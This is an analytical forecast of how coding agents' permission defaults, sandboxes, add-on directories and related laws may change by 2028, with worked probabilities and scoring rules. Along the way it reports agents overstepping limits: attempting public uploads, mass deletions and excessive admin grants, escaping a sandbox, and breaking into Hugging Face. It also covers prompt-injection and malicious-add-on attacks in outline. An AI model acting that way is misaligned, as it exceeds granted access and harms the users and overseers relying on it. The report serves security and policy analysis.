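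Old software that relied on the looser defaults slowed several of the earlier changes. Fewer systems depend on what agents are allowed to do, so tightening their defaults should take less time, but this advantage is shrinking. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes how the healthcare technology company Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its main business systems. Its engineers now follow a standard development process that their platform manager says is possible only because of auto mode. A default that cut off network access would interrupt this kind of work, and there will be more of it in 2028.

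Tighter defaults for agents should take longer to arrive because prompt injection has no clean fix. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes requiring users to explicitly allow behaviour that was previously automatic, and most packages install normally without it. An agent has no comparable feature to turn off, because it needs to read the material that might contain an attack. The vendor has to limit what a deceived agent can reach, which often gets in the way of real work.

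Researchers haven't produced an easy substitute either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users control agents' permissions. No system fully met all three of the review's criteria, which were little effort from the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that always gives the same answer in the same situation. Still, a partial fix may be enough to justify a stricter default, since GitHub changed npm's default even though malicious packages can run their code later.

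Customers' demand for access also suggests that the wait will be longer. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes.

Yet these customers, whom Anthropic picked as good examples, add limits of their own. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders. Garner Health's platform manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. In Wu and colleagues' survey, more than half of the answers about what would earn agents more autonomy were requests for limits, visibility or a way to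 undo actions. Customers thus seem to value uninterrupted work more than unlimited access. A vendor might lose few sales by adding a boundary that rarely stops the agent, but it would lose more by blocking all network access.

Accidents should shorten the wait somewhat, because users tend to notice them and the vendor can't blame a criminal. Anthropic describes three accidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods and queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs in progress. In the third, it tried to assign full administrator rights when someone had asked for read-only access to billing.

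Users may not turn such stories into demands for stricter defaults. Among developers in the survey who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents. Pressure on vendors is therefore more likely to come from employers, courts and the vendors' own losses than from worried users.

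More capable agents also make a good boundary harder to build. Anthropic has seen Claude escape a sandbox to finish a task. Willison (2026) notes that in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agent found a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied it with software packages. A sandbox that contained last year's models may need replacing, which adds to the vendor's costs as the need for a sandbox grows.

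Model reviewers could encourage or discourage sandboxing, depending on whether vendors use them to support a sandbox or to justify going without one. OpenAI's Auto-review makes a strict sandbox less disruptive by handling exceptions that would otherwise interrupt the user. Anthropic's classifier replaced most permission prompts while the sandbox stayed off, so it may have reduced the pressure to turn the sandbox on.

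Model reviewers can also make a default harder to record. When Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026, its "Needs approval" setting sometimes let Claude take actions, such as creating an email draft, without asking the user. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. A forecaster who relied on the setting's name would have recorded a human check that sometimes didn't happen.

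The effect of attackers' use of AI is also uncertain. AI could make attacks cheaper and more persistent, which would raise the harm from a weak default and give vendors more reason to tighten it. But if attackers can use AI to find a new method within days, each restriction prevents less harm, and vendors gain less from adding it. Without a measurement of either effect, leaving this factor at 1 is reasonable.

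### Three expectations

These differences suggest three ways agent permissions could develop. A serious incident could force restrictive defaults, as one arguably did at npm. Prompts could disappear while sandboxes and limits on credentials tighten. Or better models and commercial pressure could keep widening agents' access. Prompts would disappear in both of the last two cases, so their disappearance is poor evidence for choosing between them. The two cases differ in whether the technical limits on agents' access tighten or loosen.

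### A serious incident brings restrictive defaults

Willison comes closest to holding this view. In December 2025, he asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm that made headlines (Willison, 2025). He was responding to an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the "normalization of deviance", Diane Vaughan's term for how organisations get used to ignoring safety rules when nothing goes wrong. This habit contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A month later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within the year (Willison, 2026). The worst version would be a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to the packages its victims can publish.

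On this view, warnings achieve little because every harmless session makes full access seem safer. A disaster would suddenly raise the losses a vendor expects to bear, and a vendor that leaves its sandbox off could respond by turning it on in the next update. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Agenten-Sandbox* that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor already have built-in sandboxes.

npm is the best historical match, because it changed its default only after the attacks of 2025 and 2026, despite years of warnings.

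The events of summer 2026 are much harder to reconcile with the expectation that incidents drive change. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in August Anthropic removed most approval prompts from Claude Code. People who hold this expectation can reply that the break-in began in another company's evaluation and harmed no Claude Code customers, and that Anthropic replaced the prompts with a check that performed better in its tests.

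That is a fair answer, but the same reasoning could explain away any incident that leads to no restriction. To make the expectation testable, the people who hold it need to say beforehand what kind of incident would count and how soon afterwards they expect the defaults to change.

They also need to estimate how likely the incident is. Willison admitted in January that he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and none had happened. To use invented numbers, a disaster might have a 20% chance of happening within two years and, if it happens, a 70% chance of bringing restrictive defaults in that time. The possibility of a disaster would then add only 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points, to the forecast, even if they are right about what a disaster would do.

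### Prompts disappear while boundaries tighten

OpenAI already runs Codex internally on this principle. It says the agent should be productive inside a bounded environment, do routine low-risk work without interruption, and stop for review before riskier actions. Codex's login credentials stay in the operating system's protected store. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes combining the Codex sandbox and Auto-review with a separate identity for the agent.

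Anthropic argues that a tight boundary lets a company relax its supervision, and that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the user, the model or an attacker is at fault. When Anthropic first released auto mode as an option, Willison also wanted a robust sandbox by default, and distrusted AI-based protections because their decisions can vary.

The commercial argument is that vendors would tighten boundaries for their own benefit, without waiting for a disaster. Customers dislike prompts, and a good boundary lets a vendor remove them without exposing everything on the machine. Docker's system-call filter fits this argument best, since Docker added it before any known disaster and it restricted strangers' programs without asking users to make decisions.

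Claude Code fits the comparison badly because its default permissions loosened. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described approval for every file write and shell command as "a safe default". Months later Anthropic dropped that default and still left the sandbox off. It also moved parts of Claude Cowork outside the virtual machine.

Supporters of this expectation can reply that Claude Code's sandbox only needs to become easier to configure, and that Cowork still runs the agent's code inside the virtual machine. The point about Cowork is convincing for the program that controls the agent, but less so for local tool servers, which now run outside the virtual machine. Claude Code's sandbox may stay off for a long time, as Kubernetes' system-call filter has.

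The evidence on credentials is weaker still. OpenAI protects Codex's own logins, but by default Codex's commands can still read a developer's AWS keys. A change that made customers' credentials unreadable by default would support this expectation much more strongly than another reduction in prompts.

### Access keeps widening

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now routine. It argued that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team, "the cost of not deploying grows large enough" to favour adoption, "as long as products can be made safe".

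Some Anthropic staff think the condition is nearly met. Willison (2026) quotes one of them, Cat Wu, as saying that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the risks are far lower than with an average human reviewer. Wu and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, also said almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode.

The strongest version of the argument is that as models improve, failures become less likely and a company that withholds access gives up more work every year, while its competitors get that work done. The closest historical case is Chrome extensions' access to websites, although that default stayed broad rather than becoming looser. Office 2007 is the best example of a default that did loosen.

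A model that fails less often can still cause more harm if each failure can do more damage. For example, if one session in 100 causes $10,000 of damage, the average loss is $100 per session. If a better model fails in one session in 1,000 but has enough access to cause $200,000 of damage each time, the average loss rises to $200. Anthropic says the potential damage only grows as capabilities and access expand.

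In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's potential for damage too high. That decision is the hardest to reconcile with this expectation. Codex also fits the expectation poorly, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same customers but keeps the sandbox on and commands' network access off by default.

Those who expect wider access can call these delays and conditions rather than reversals. Anthropic expected to release similarly capable models more broadly once defenders had strengthened critical systems. Codex's Windows sandbox replaced frequent prompts, so the agent could do more on its own. But people who argue this way concede much to the previous expectation, because they treat boundaries as the means of widening access. The two sides still disagree about whether vendors will keep those boundaries once their models seem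 safe without them.

The evidence that models are safe enough is still disputed. None of Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious package disguised as part of a project's normal setup. On 27 August, less than two weeks after the default changed, Willison (2026) reported that Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode and said it worked 80% of the time. If that result holds up, classifier review alone doesn't meet Anthropic's condition for wider access, and leaving Claude Code's sandbox off becomes harder to justify.

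## A worked forecast of agent permissions for 2027 and 2028

The forecast "agent permissions will tighten" is too vague to mark right or wrong. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists two changes from 2026 that could lead judges to opposite verdicts. In May, Cursor stopped offering new users a mode that asked before every action. In October, it added a mode that asks before the agent reads files outside the project.

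The six questions below are narrower. Each has two deadlines, 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2028. The probabilities are this report's estimates as of 5 December 2026.

| Question | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | Range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will at least four of five coding agents sandbox commands and deny open network access by default? | 13% | 35% | 10–62% |
| Will any of the five return to human approval of each action as its default? | 3% | 5% | 2–10% |
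| Will the largest add-on directory require verified publishers? | 6% | 12% | 6–22% |
| Will add-ons get a default waiting period? | 23% | 39% | 22–63% |
| Will full-access mode require an isolated machine or an administrator? | 8% | 15% | 8–29% |
| Will a binding law prescribe agent defaults? | 2% | 5% | 2–9% |

The five agents are Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI. The 2028 probabilities add up to 1.11, so the expected number of "yes" outcomes among the six is about one. The ranges show roughly where each figure would move if the typical wait for a change were twice or half as long as assumed.

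### Rules for settling the questions

Defaults can differ by plan, operating system and version, so every question about an agent concerns a new individual customer on a Mac who installs the ordinary version and changes no settings. Macs are the simplest choice because Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows. Anthropic tells Windows users to run Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux system that Microsoft provides for Windows, if they want the sandbox.

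This forecast focuses on individuals because companies often get protections first. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic started scanning Claude add-ons for malicious code, but only for Enterprise plans, which have a minimum of 20 seats. Looking only at the Enterprise plan would miss that a ten-person company doesn't have this default.

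A change must also last at least 30 days to count. Anthropic can turn off auto mode from its servers, and new Claude Code sessions then start with approval prompts. Without a minimum duration, a weekend outage could decide the answer to the second question.

| Question | Counts as yes | Does not count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Ordinary shell commands run inside a technical boundary and can't contact arbitrary addresses unless a person or classifier approves | A sandbox that is on by default only for companies | Vendors' documentation |
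| Human approval | An agent that had dropped the practice asks a person before every file edit and every command that does more than read | An agent that asked all along | Vendors' documentation |
| Verified publishers | ClawHub, or a directory that lists more add-ons, checks every new publisher's legal identity or control of a web domain | A GitHub account or a malware scan | The directory's publishing rules |
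| Waiting period | ClawHub or any of the five agents holds back new add-on versions for at least 24 hours | A hold that ends when a scan finishes | Documentation of ClawHub and the agents |
| Full access | Claude Code or Codex refuses the mode outside a container or virtual machine unless an organisation's administrator allows it | A warning, or typing one's own password | Vendors' documentation |
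| Law | A law in force in the EU, the UK, China or the United States (federal or state) requires a particular permission setting as the default for agents | A general duty to be secure, a voluntary standard, or an order against one company | The official text of the law |

Whoever judges the forecast should save a copy of the documentation on the day of the deadline, because vendors rewrite it often. If the documentation is unclear, the judge can install the agent on a clean Mac and have it run two harmless commands, one that writes a file outside the project and one that contacts an address that isn't on any approved list.

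### Which agents already qualify

Two of the five agents already meet the first test. Codex runs commands in a sandbox with the network off. Cursor made Auto-review its recommended default on 29 May 2026. This mode runs shell commands in a sandbox when it can and sends other calls to a classifier unless the user has already allowed them.

Cursor's sandboxed commands can contact only approved addresses, but the built-in list is long. It includes GitHub, several package registries and `*.googleapis.com`, which covers Google's cloud storage. Attackers can rent storage there, so a malicious command might send a stolen file to an approved address, as happened in the Claude Cowork case. Cornelißen warns that a list of domains doesn't control what a program sends to them. Cursor still counts as a yes because the question is about open access.

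Claude Code doesn't qualify because its sandbox is off by default, and neither does Copilot. GitHub (2026) added a sandbox to the Copilot app in September but left it off by default. On 7 October, GitHub (2026) made the sandbox generally available and let companies require it, but gave no date for turning it on for everyone.

The evidence on Google is older and weaker. The blogger DeepakNess quotes Google's documentation for Antigravity, another of its coding agents, as saying that the sandbox was off by default "but this may change in future releases". According to *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents*, turning the sandbox on also cuts off network access unless the user allows it. DeepakNess tried the sandbox but switched it off again because it kept prompting for the same administrator command to change a folder's ownership. Google would have to fix faults like this before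 it could impose the sandbox on everyone. Google has offered more than one coding agent, so the question applies to whichever one it recommends to new users at the deadline.

The forecast resolves yes only if two of these three vendors change their default and Codex and Cursor keep theirs. Rivals outside the five don't count, but they are some evidence that the change is practical. The code editor Zed, for instance, sandboxes its agent by default and asks the user when the agent needs more access.

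### The sandbox calculation in full

If a default has a constant yearly chance of changing, the probability that it changes within *t* years is

*P* = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*),

where *m* is the median lag, the time by which half of such defaults would have changed. This is the earlier formula 1 − e^(−*rt*) in another form, with *m* = 0.693 ÷ *r*.

1. **Time available.** From 5 December 2026 to the end of 2028 is 2.07 years.
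2. **Historical lag.** The older defaults changed at a rate of 0.081 a year, so *m* = 0.693 ÷ 0.081 ≈ 8.6 years. With no adjustment, each vendor has a 15% chance of changing in time.
3. **Adjustment for each vendor.** Copilot and Google get a rate three times as high, which shortens *m* to 2.9 years. Claude Code gets twice the usual rate, so its *m* is 4.3 years.
4. **Chance for each vendor.** For Copilot and for Google, 1 − 2^(−2.07/2.9) ≈ 39%. For Claude Code, 1 − 2^(−2.07/4.3) ≈ 28%.
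5. **Chance of at least two.** The chance that all three change is 0.39 × 0.39 × 0.28 ≈ 4%. The chance that only Copilot and Google do is 0.39 × 0.39 × 0.72 ≈ 11%. The chance that Claude Code and exactly one of the others do is 2 × 0.39 × 0.61 × 0.28 ≈ 13%. The total, before rounding, is 29%.

The historical evidence supports a factor of three at most. That factor seems reasonable for Copilot and Google because both have already built a sandbox, and Codex and Cursor have shown that developers will accept one as the default. Google's factor is less certain than Copilot's because the evidence for it is old.

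Claude Code gets a lower factor because Anthropic has just chosen classifier review as its main protection. But one obstacle, configuring the sandbox, has become smaller. Anthropic now describes a method in which Claude names the addresses a command needs and the classifier reviews them with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox allows access to those addresses for that command only. If this works well in practice, it will remove much of the configuration work.

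The three vendors' decisions are linked, because a bad attack, or one vendor's successful change, would push the others to change too. The 29% estimate leaves this out. Suppose that in a third of possible futures something pushes all three, giving each a 70% chance of changing, and that otherwise each has an 18% chance. The average vendor's chance is still about 35%, but the chance that at least two change rises to 32%.

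Codex or Cursor might also loosen its default. I assume a 10% chance that one of them does. All three of the others would then have to change, which has a 12% chance under the same assumptions. The overall probability is 0.9 × 32% + 0.1 × 12% = 30%.

The final estimate is 35%. This includes five points added by judgement because, since the attacks of 2025, package managers have turned several optional protections into defaults within about a year. The same steps give about 11% for the end of 2027, and a similar adjustment raises that to 13%.

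### A return to approval prompts

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have all moved away from asking about each action. Any of them could go back, but none has shown any sign of it. In August Anthropic said it planned to extend auto mode to business customers within about a month, and it has since done so. Cursor's users can still get a prompt for everything, but only by choosing the mode that runs approved commands and leaving the list of approved commands empty.

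The history of older software also gives little reason to expect a quick reversal. Microsoft loosened the macro default in Office 2007 and took 15 years to tighten it again. Anthropic would also have to explain why it was bringing back a check that did so badly in its own experiment.

A yes would most plausibly come from an emergency in which attackers found a reliable way to fool a vendor's classifier and the vendor had no sandbox ready to turn on. Prompts would then be the obvious fallback, and Claude Code already falls back to them when auto mode is unavailable. But the vendor would probably repair the classifier before the 30 days that the rule requires had passed.

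A tenth of the historical rate seems about right, which makes *m* 86 years for each agent. Each agent then has a 1.7% chance of returning to prompts by the end of 2028, and the chance that at least one of the three does is about 5%.

### Verified publishers

ClawHub has acted quickly against skills with false names. According to a brief, automatically written report, DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能* ("23 skills posing as official on the ClawHub plugin market"), Manifold Security examined 1,508 skills there in June 2026 and found 23 whose names began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/" although outsiders had published them. There was no evidence of malicious code. ClawHub tightened its control of names on 17 June, the day Manifold published its findings, and had removed all 23 skills by 19 June. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) treated the episode as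 a sign of a wider weakness in how agents get their add-ons.

Controlling names stops a stranger from posing as OpenClaw, but the stranger can still publish under another name. Checking identities would be much harder, because ClawHub would have to handle documents or domain records from people in many countries. It would also lose hobbyists who don't want to provide them. npm and Docker Hub let nearly anyone publish for many years, despite repeated attacks.

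The benefit of identity checks is also smaller than it looks. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker copied popular skills and added password-stealing malware. On 26 November, the firm AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories that still carried the malicious files. Twenty belonged to real developers, who would have passed an identity check, because the attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add the files.

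Attackers can avoid directories altogether. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* reported on tool servers that posed as software for cryptocurrency exchanges. People who got them from GitHub would have bypassed any directory checks.

At three quarters of the historical rate, *m* is 11.4 years and the chance by the end of 2028 is 12%. The most likely alternative is an optional verification badge for publishers, which wouldn't count.

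### A waiting period for add-ons

A default wait before adopting new releases requires no action from the user. pnpm and Dependabot both made one the default in 2026, so there is already a model to follow. Agent add-ons also have the problem that these waits address. TechRadar reported in August that some attackers publish a harmless skill and change it later.

At least one company has built its own version. In Workloft's *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe recording a fingerprint of each of the 60 skills, plugins and local tool packages on the company's main agent machine. A daily check takes about six seconds and raises an alarm if any file has changed. The company then waits 14 days before trusting the changed version, unless someone overrides the wait with a written reason. The system handled all ten planted test cases correctly, though Workloft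 designed both the system and the test.

The attacker in AIR Security's case, however, had been publishing fake skills since July, about four months before the firm's report, so a wait of a few days would have protected few victims. One of the skills was still available on the directory skills.sh with passes from three security audits. A wait also can't delay changes to a remote tool server.

Three times the historical rate gives a 39% chance by the end of 2028. The multiplier is high because the change would break little and because ClawHub or any one of the five agents would be enough for a yes. It would be higher if one of them already offered a wait as an option, as Dependabot did for a year before changing its default.

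### Restrictions on full access

Claude Code already has one rule of this type. On Macs and Linux, it won't start in full-access mode with administrator rights unless it detects that it is in a recognised sandbox. Anthropic also lets an organisation's administrators block the mode, and GitHub lets them require Copilot's sandbox. An individual with an ordinary account can still use full-access mode just by accepting a warning.

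Other changes loosen permissions. Anthropic has added a setting, whose name includes the words "even more dangerously", that removes the prompt full-access mode shows before deleting critical folders. The documentation advises using it only in an isolated environment whose contents users don't need to keep, but users decide whether to follow that advice.

Restricting full access would affect many people. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used full-access mode or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command. Some full-access sessions run inside containers and would continue as before. Docker's sandbox for coding agents, for example, runs Cursor in full-access mode by default. As such products spread, a vendor could require isolation with less disruption.

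Among makers of the older tools, only browser makers removed the easy way to bypass a new default. Half the historical rate therefore seems reasonable for a single agent, which gives an *m* of about 17 years and an 8% chance by the end of 2028. Either Claude Code or Codex would be enough for the forecast to resolve yes, so the combined chance is about 15%.

### Laws and official standards

No legal requirement caused any of the seven completed changes in older tools. Together with the four unfinished cases, they cover 86.4 years of exposure. A rate of zero would be overconfident, so the forecast starts from one legally required change in 86.4 years, as if the first were about to happen. That gives an *m* of 60 years. Governments pay much more attention to AI than they did to install scripts, which justifies doubling the rate. The chance of a legally required change is then 2% by the end of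 2027 and 5% by the end of 2028.

The forecast depends more on the wording of the question than on the arithmetic. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires products with digital elements to have a secure configuration by default. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, less than three weeks before the first deadline, and would probably cover coding agents that people install on their own computers. If the question counted general duties like this one, it would almost certainly resolve as yes. But the Act doesn't specify whether a coding agent needs a sandbox or may use the network, and each maker could argue that its current default is secure.

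A European technical standard might later explain what the duty means for agents, but it would not count either, because companies can usually show in other ways that they comply. The EU's AI Act also does not settle the matter, because it specifies no permission setting for coding agents.

In the United States, the official work on agents is voluntary. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported in February that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had started a programme on the security, identity and compatibility of agents. The law firm Pillsbury describes it as an early-stage effort to support industry-developed standards, which the firm expects to cover misuse and privilege escalation, in which a program gains more rights than it should. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses,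 also publishes voluntary guidance.

Voluntary standards could still affect the other questions. If large customers began to demand compliance with a NIST standard that included a default sandbox, GitHub and Anthropic would have a commercial reason to adopt a default sandbox. A published draft with that requirement should raise the sandbox forecast by about five points but leave the forecast for a binding law almost unchanged.

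### When to change the numbers

The table gives the probability of a yes by the end of 2028 after each of four possible developments. In the first three, the event happens around mid-2027, and in the last, nothing relevant happens all year.

| Question | Now | Self-spreading agent attack | Large court judgment | Another of the five turns on its sandbox | Quiet 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes in four of five agents | 35% | 50% | 45% | 50% | 12% |
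| Return to human approval | 5% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Verified publishers | 12% | 25% | 15% | 12% | 6% |
| Waiting period | 39% | 60% | 45% | 40% | 21% |
| Full access restricted | 15% | 25% | 30% | 18% | 8% |
| Binding law | 5% | 8% | 5% | 5% | 2% |

**A self-spreading agent attack** means a worm that passes from one user's agent to another's and does documented harm to at least 1,000 people or organisations. The closest published forecast is Willison's prediction that coding agents would have their "Challenger disaster" during 2026, though it doesn't cover the defaults that might follow. npm kept its default for ten months after Shai-Hulud, so doubling the rate of change is more reasonable than expecting an immediate response. A worm that spreads through skills would put most of the pressure on directories, while one that spreads through text in web pages would be more informative about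 sandboxes.

**A court judgment** should change the forecast a lot only if it makes a vendor pay for harm that a customer's agent caused. In that case, the probability of a restriction on full access should rise most, because a company facing such claims would want to show that it hadn't offered the dangerous mode casually. California's pending suit against OpenAI concerns the company's own tests, so a judgment there should change the forecast about a third as much.

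**Another vendor's sandbox** would raise the first forecast mainly because fewer agents would still have to change. If Copilot changed in mid-2027, only one more would have to follow by the end of 2028. With a 30% chance for Google and 21% for Claude Code, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.70 × 0.79 ≈ 45%. The table adds five points because Copilot's change would put pressure on the remaining vendors. If a rival directory began to verify its publishers, the forecast for publisher verification would similarly rise from 12% to about 20%.

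A quiet year lowers every forecast, mostly because less time remains for a change. The historical rate would fall only slightly, from 7 ÷ 86.4 = 0.081 to 7 ÷ 90.4 = 0.077, after another year without a change in the four unfinished older defaults. If the rate is constant, the chance of a change in 2028 after a quiet 2027 is therefore close to today's estimate for 2027 alone.

The conditional forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must also average to the current forecast of 35%, so if every possible outcome would raise the forecast, it is already too low. For example, if a worm has a 20% chance of appearing and would raise the sandbox forecast to 50%, the forecast without a worm must be about 31%, because 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% ≈ 35%.

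Routine news should change the forecast little or not at all. Researchers report malicious add-ons almost every month, and the current probabilities already account for more such reports. A vendor's dated announcement is stronger evidence, because five of the six in the historical cases led to the new default within a year. One from GitHub should raise Copilot's own chance from 39% to about 80%. Google's remark that its default "may change" has no date, so it should barely affect the forecast.

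### How to score the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The sandbox forecast of 35% would score 0.65² ≈ 0.42 if the change happened and 0.35² ≈ 0.12 if it didn't.

A score means more beside a simple rival. One such rival gives every question the unadjusted historical figure for two years, 15%.

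| Outcome by the end of 2028 | This forecast | 15% for every question |
|---|---|---|
| No question settles as yes | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| Only sandboxes and waiting periods settle as yes | 0.139 | 0.256 |

If nothing changes, the adjustments for agents will have made this forecast less accurate than its simple rival. They will have improved it considerably if sandboxes and waiting periods both become defaults.

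Six questions are too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Giving each question two deadlines doesn't create twelve independent tests, because a default that changes in 2027 will usually still be in place in 2028. To learn more, the scorer should also record which vendors changed their defaults and when. If Copilot and Google both took more than two years, for example, the factor of three was probably too high, even if the other questions came out as expected.

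Forecasters who update their probabilities should keep every dated version and average the scores over time. Otherwise someone could move to 95% the day before a deadline and claim full credit.

### The errors most likely to spoil it

The median lag is the weakest number. It comes from only eleven cases, most from a time when software companies worked more slowly. In the sandbox calculation, doubling the lag lowers the result from 29% to 10%, and halving it gives 62%. An error in the lag would push all the forecasts in the same direction.

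A product could also change so much that the question about it no longer matters much. Cursor's cloud agents run on dedicated machines and never ask for approval. If most developers move to agents like these, the defaults for agents on developers' own computers will matter less, and vendors may not change them. The judge should still settle the questions as written, but note what share of agent work has moved to the cloud.

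Labels can also be misleading. Cursor calls Auto-review its "recommended default", but it may not have changed the setting for existing customers. A mode called "sandboxed" may let some commands run outside the sandbox. The fresh installation and the two test commands are therefore better evidence than the name of a setting.

Even if the answer on sandboxes is yes, some thefts would still be possible. With Claude Code's sandbox turned on, shell commands can still read the `.aws/credentials` file by default, and tool servers run outside the sandbox. The fake servers that The Hacker News described started their malware before the agent had made its first tool call. GitHub's sandbox can cover local tool servers where Copilot supports it, but the rule for the first question covers only shell commands. A forecast of thefts would need a separate question about whether agents can read stored keys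 by default.
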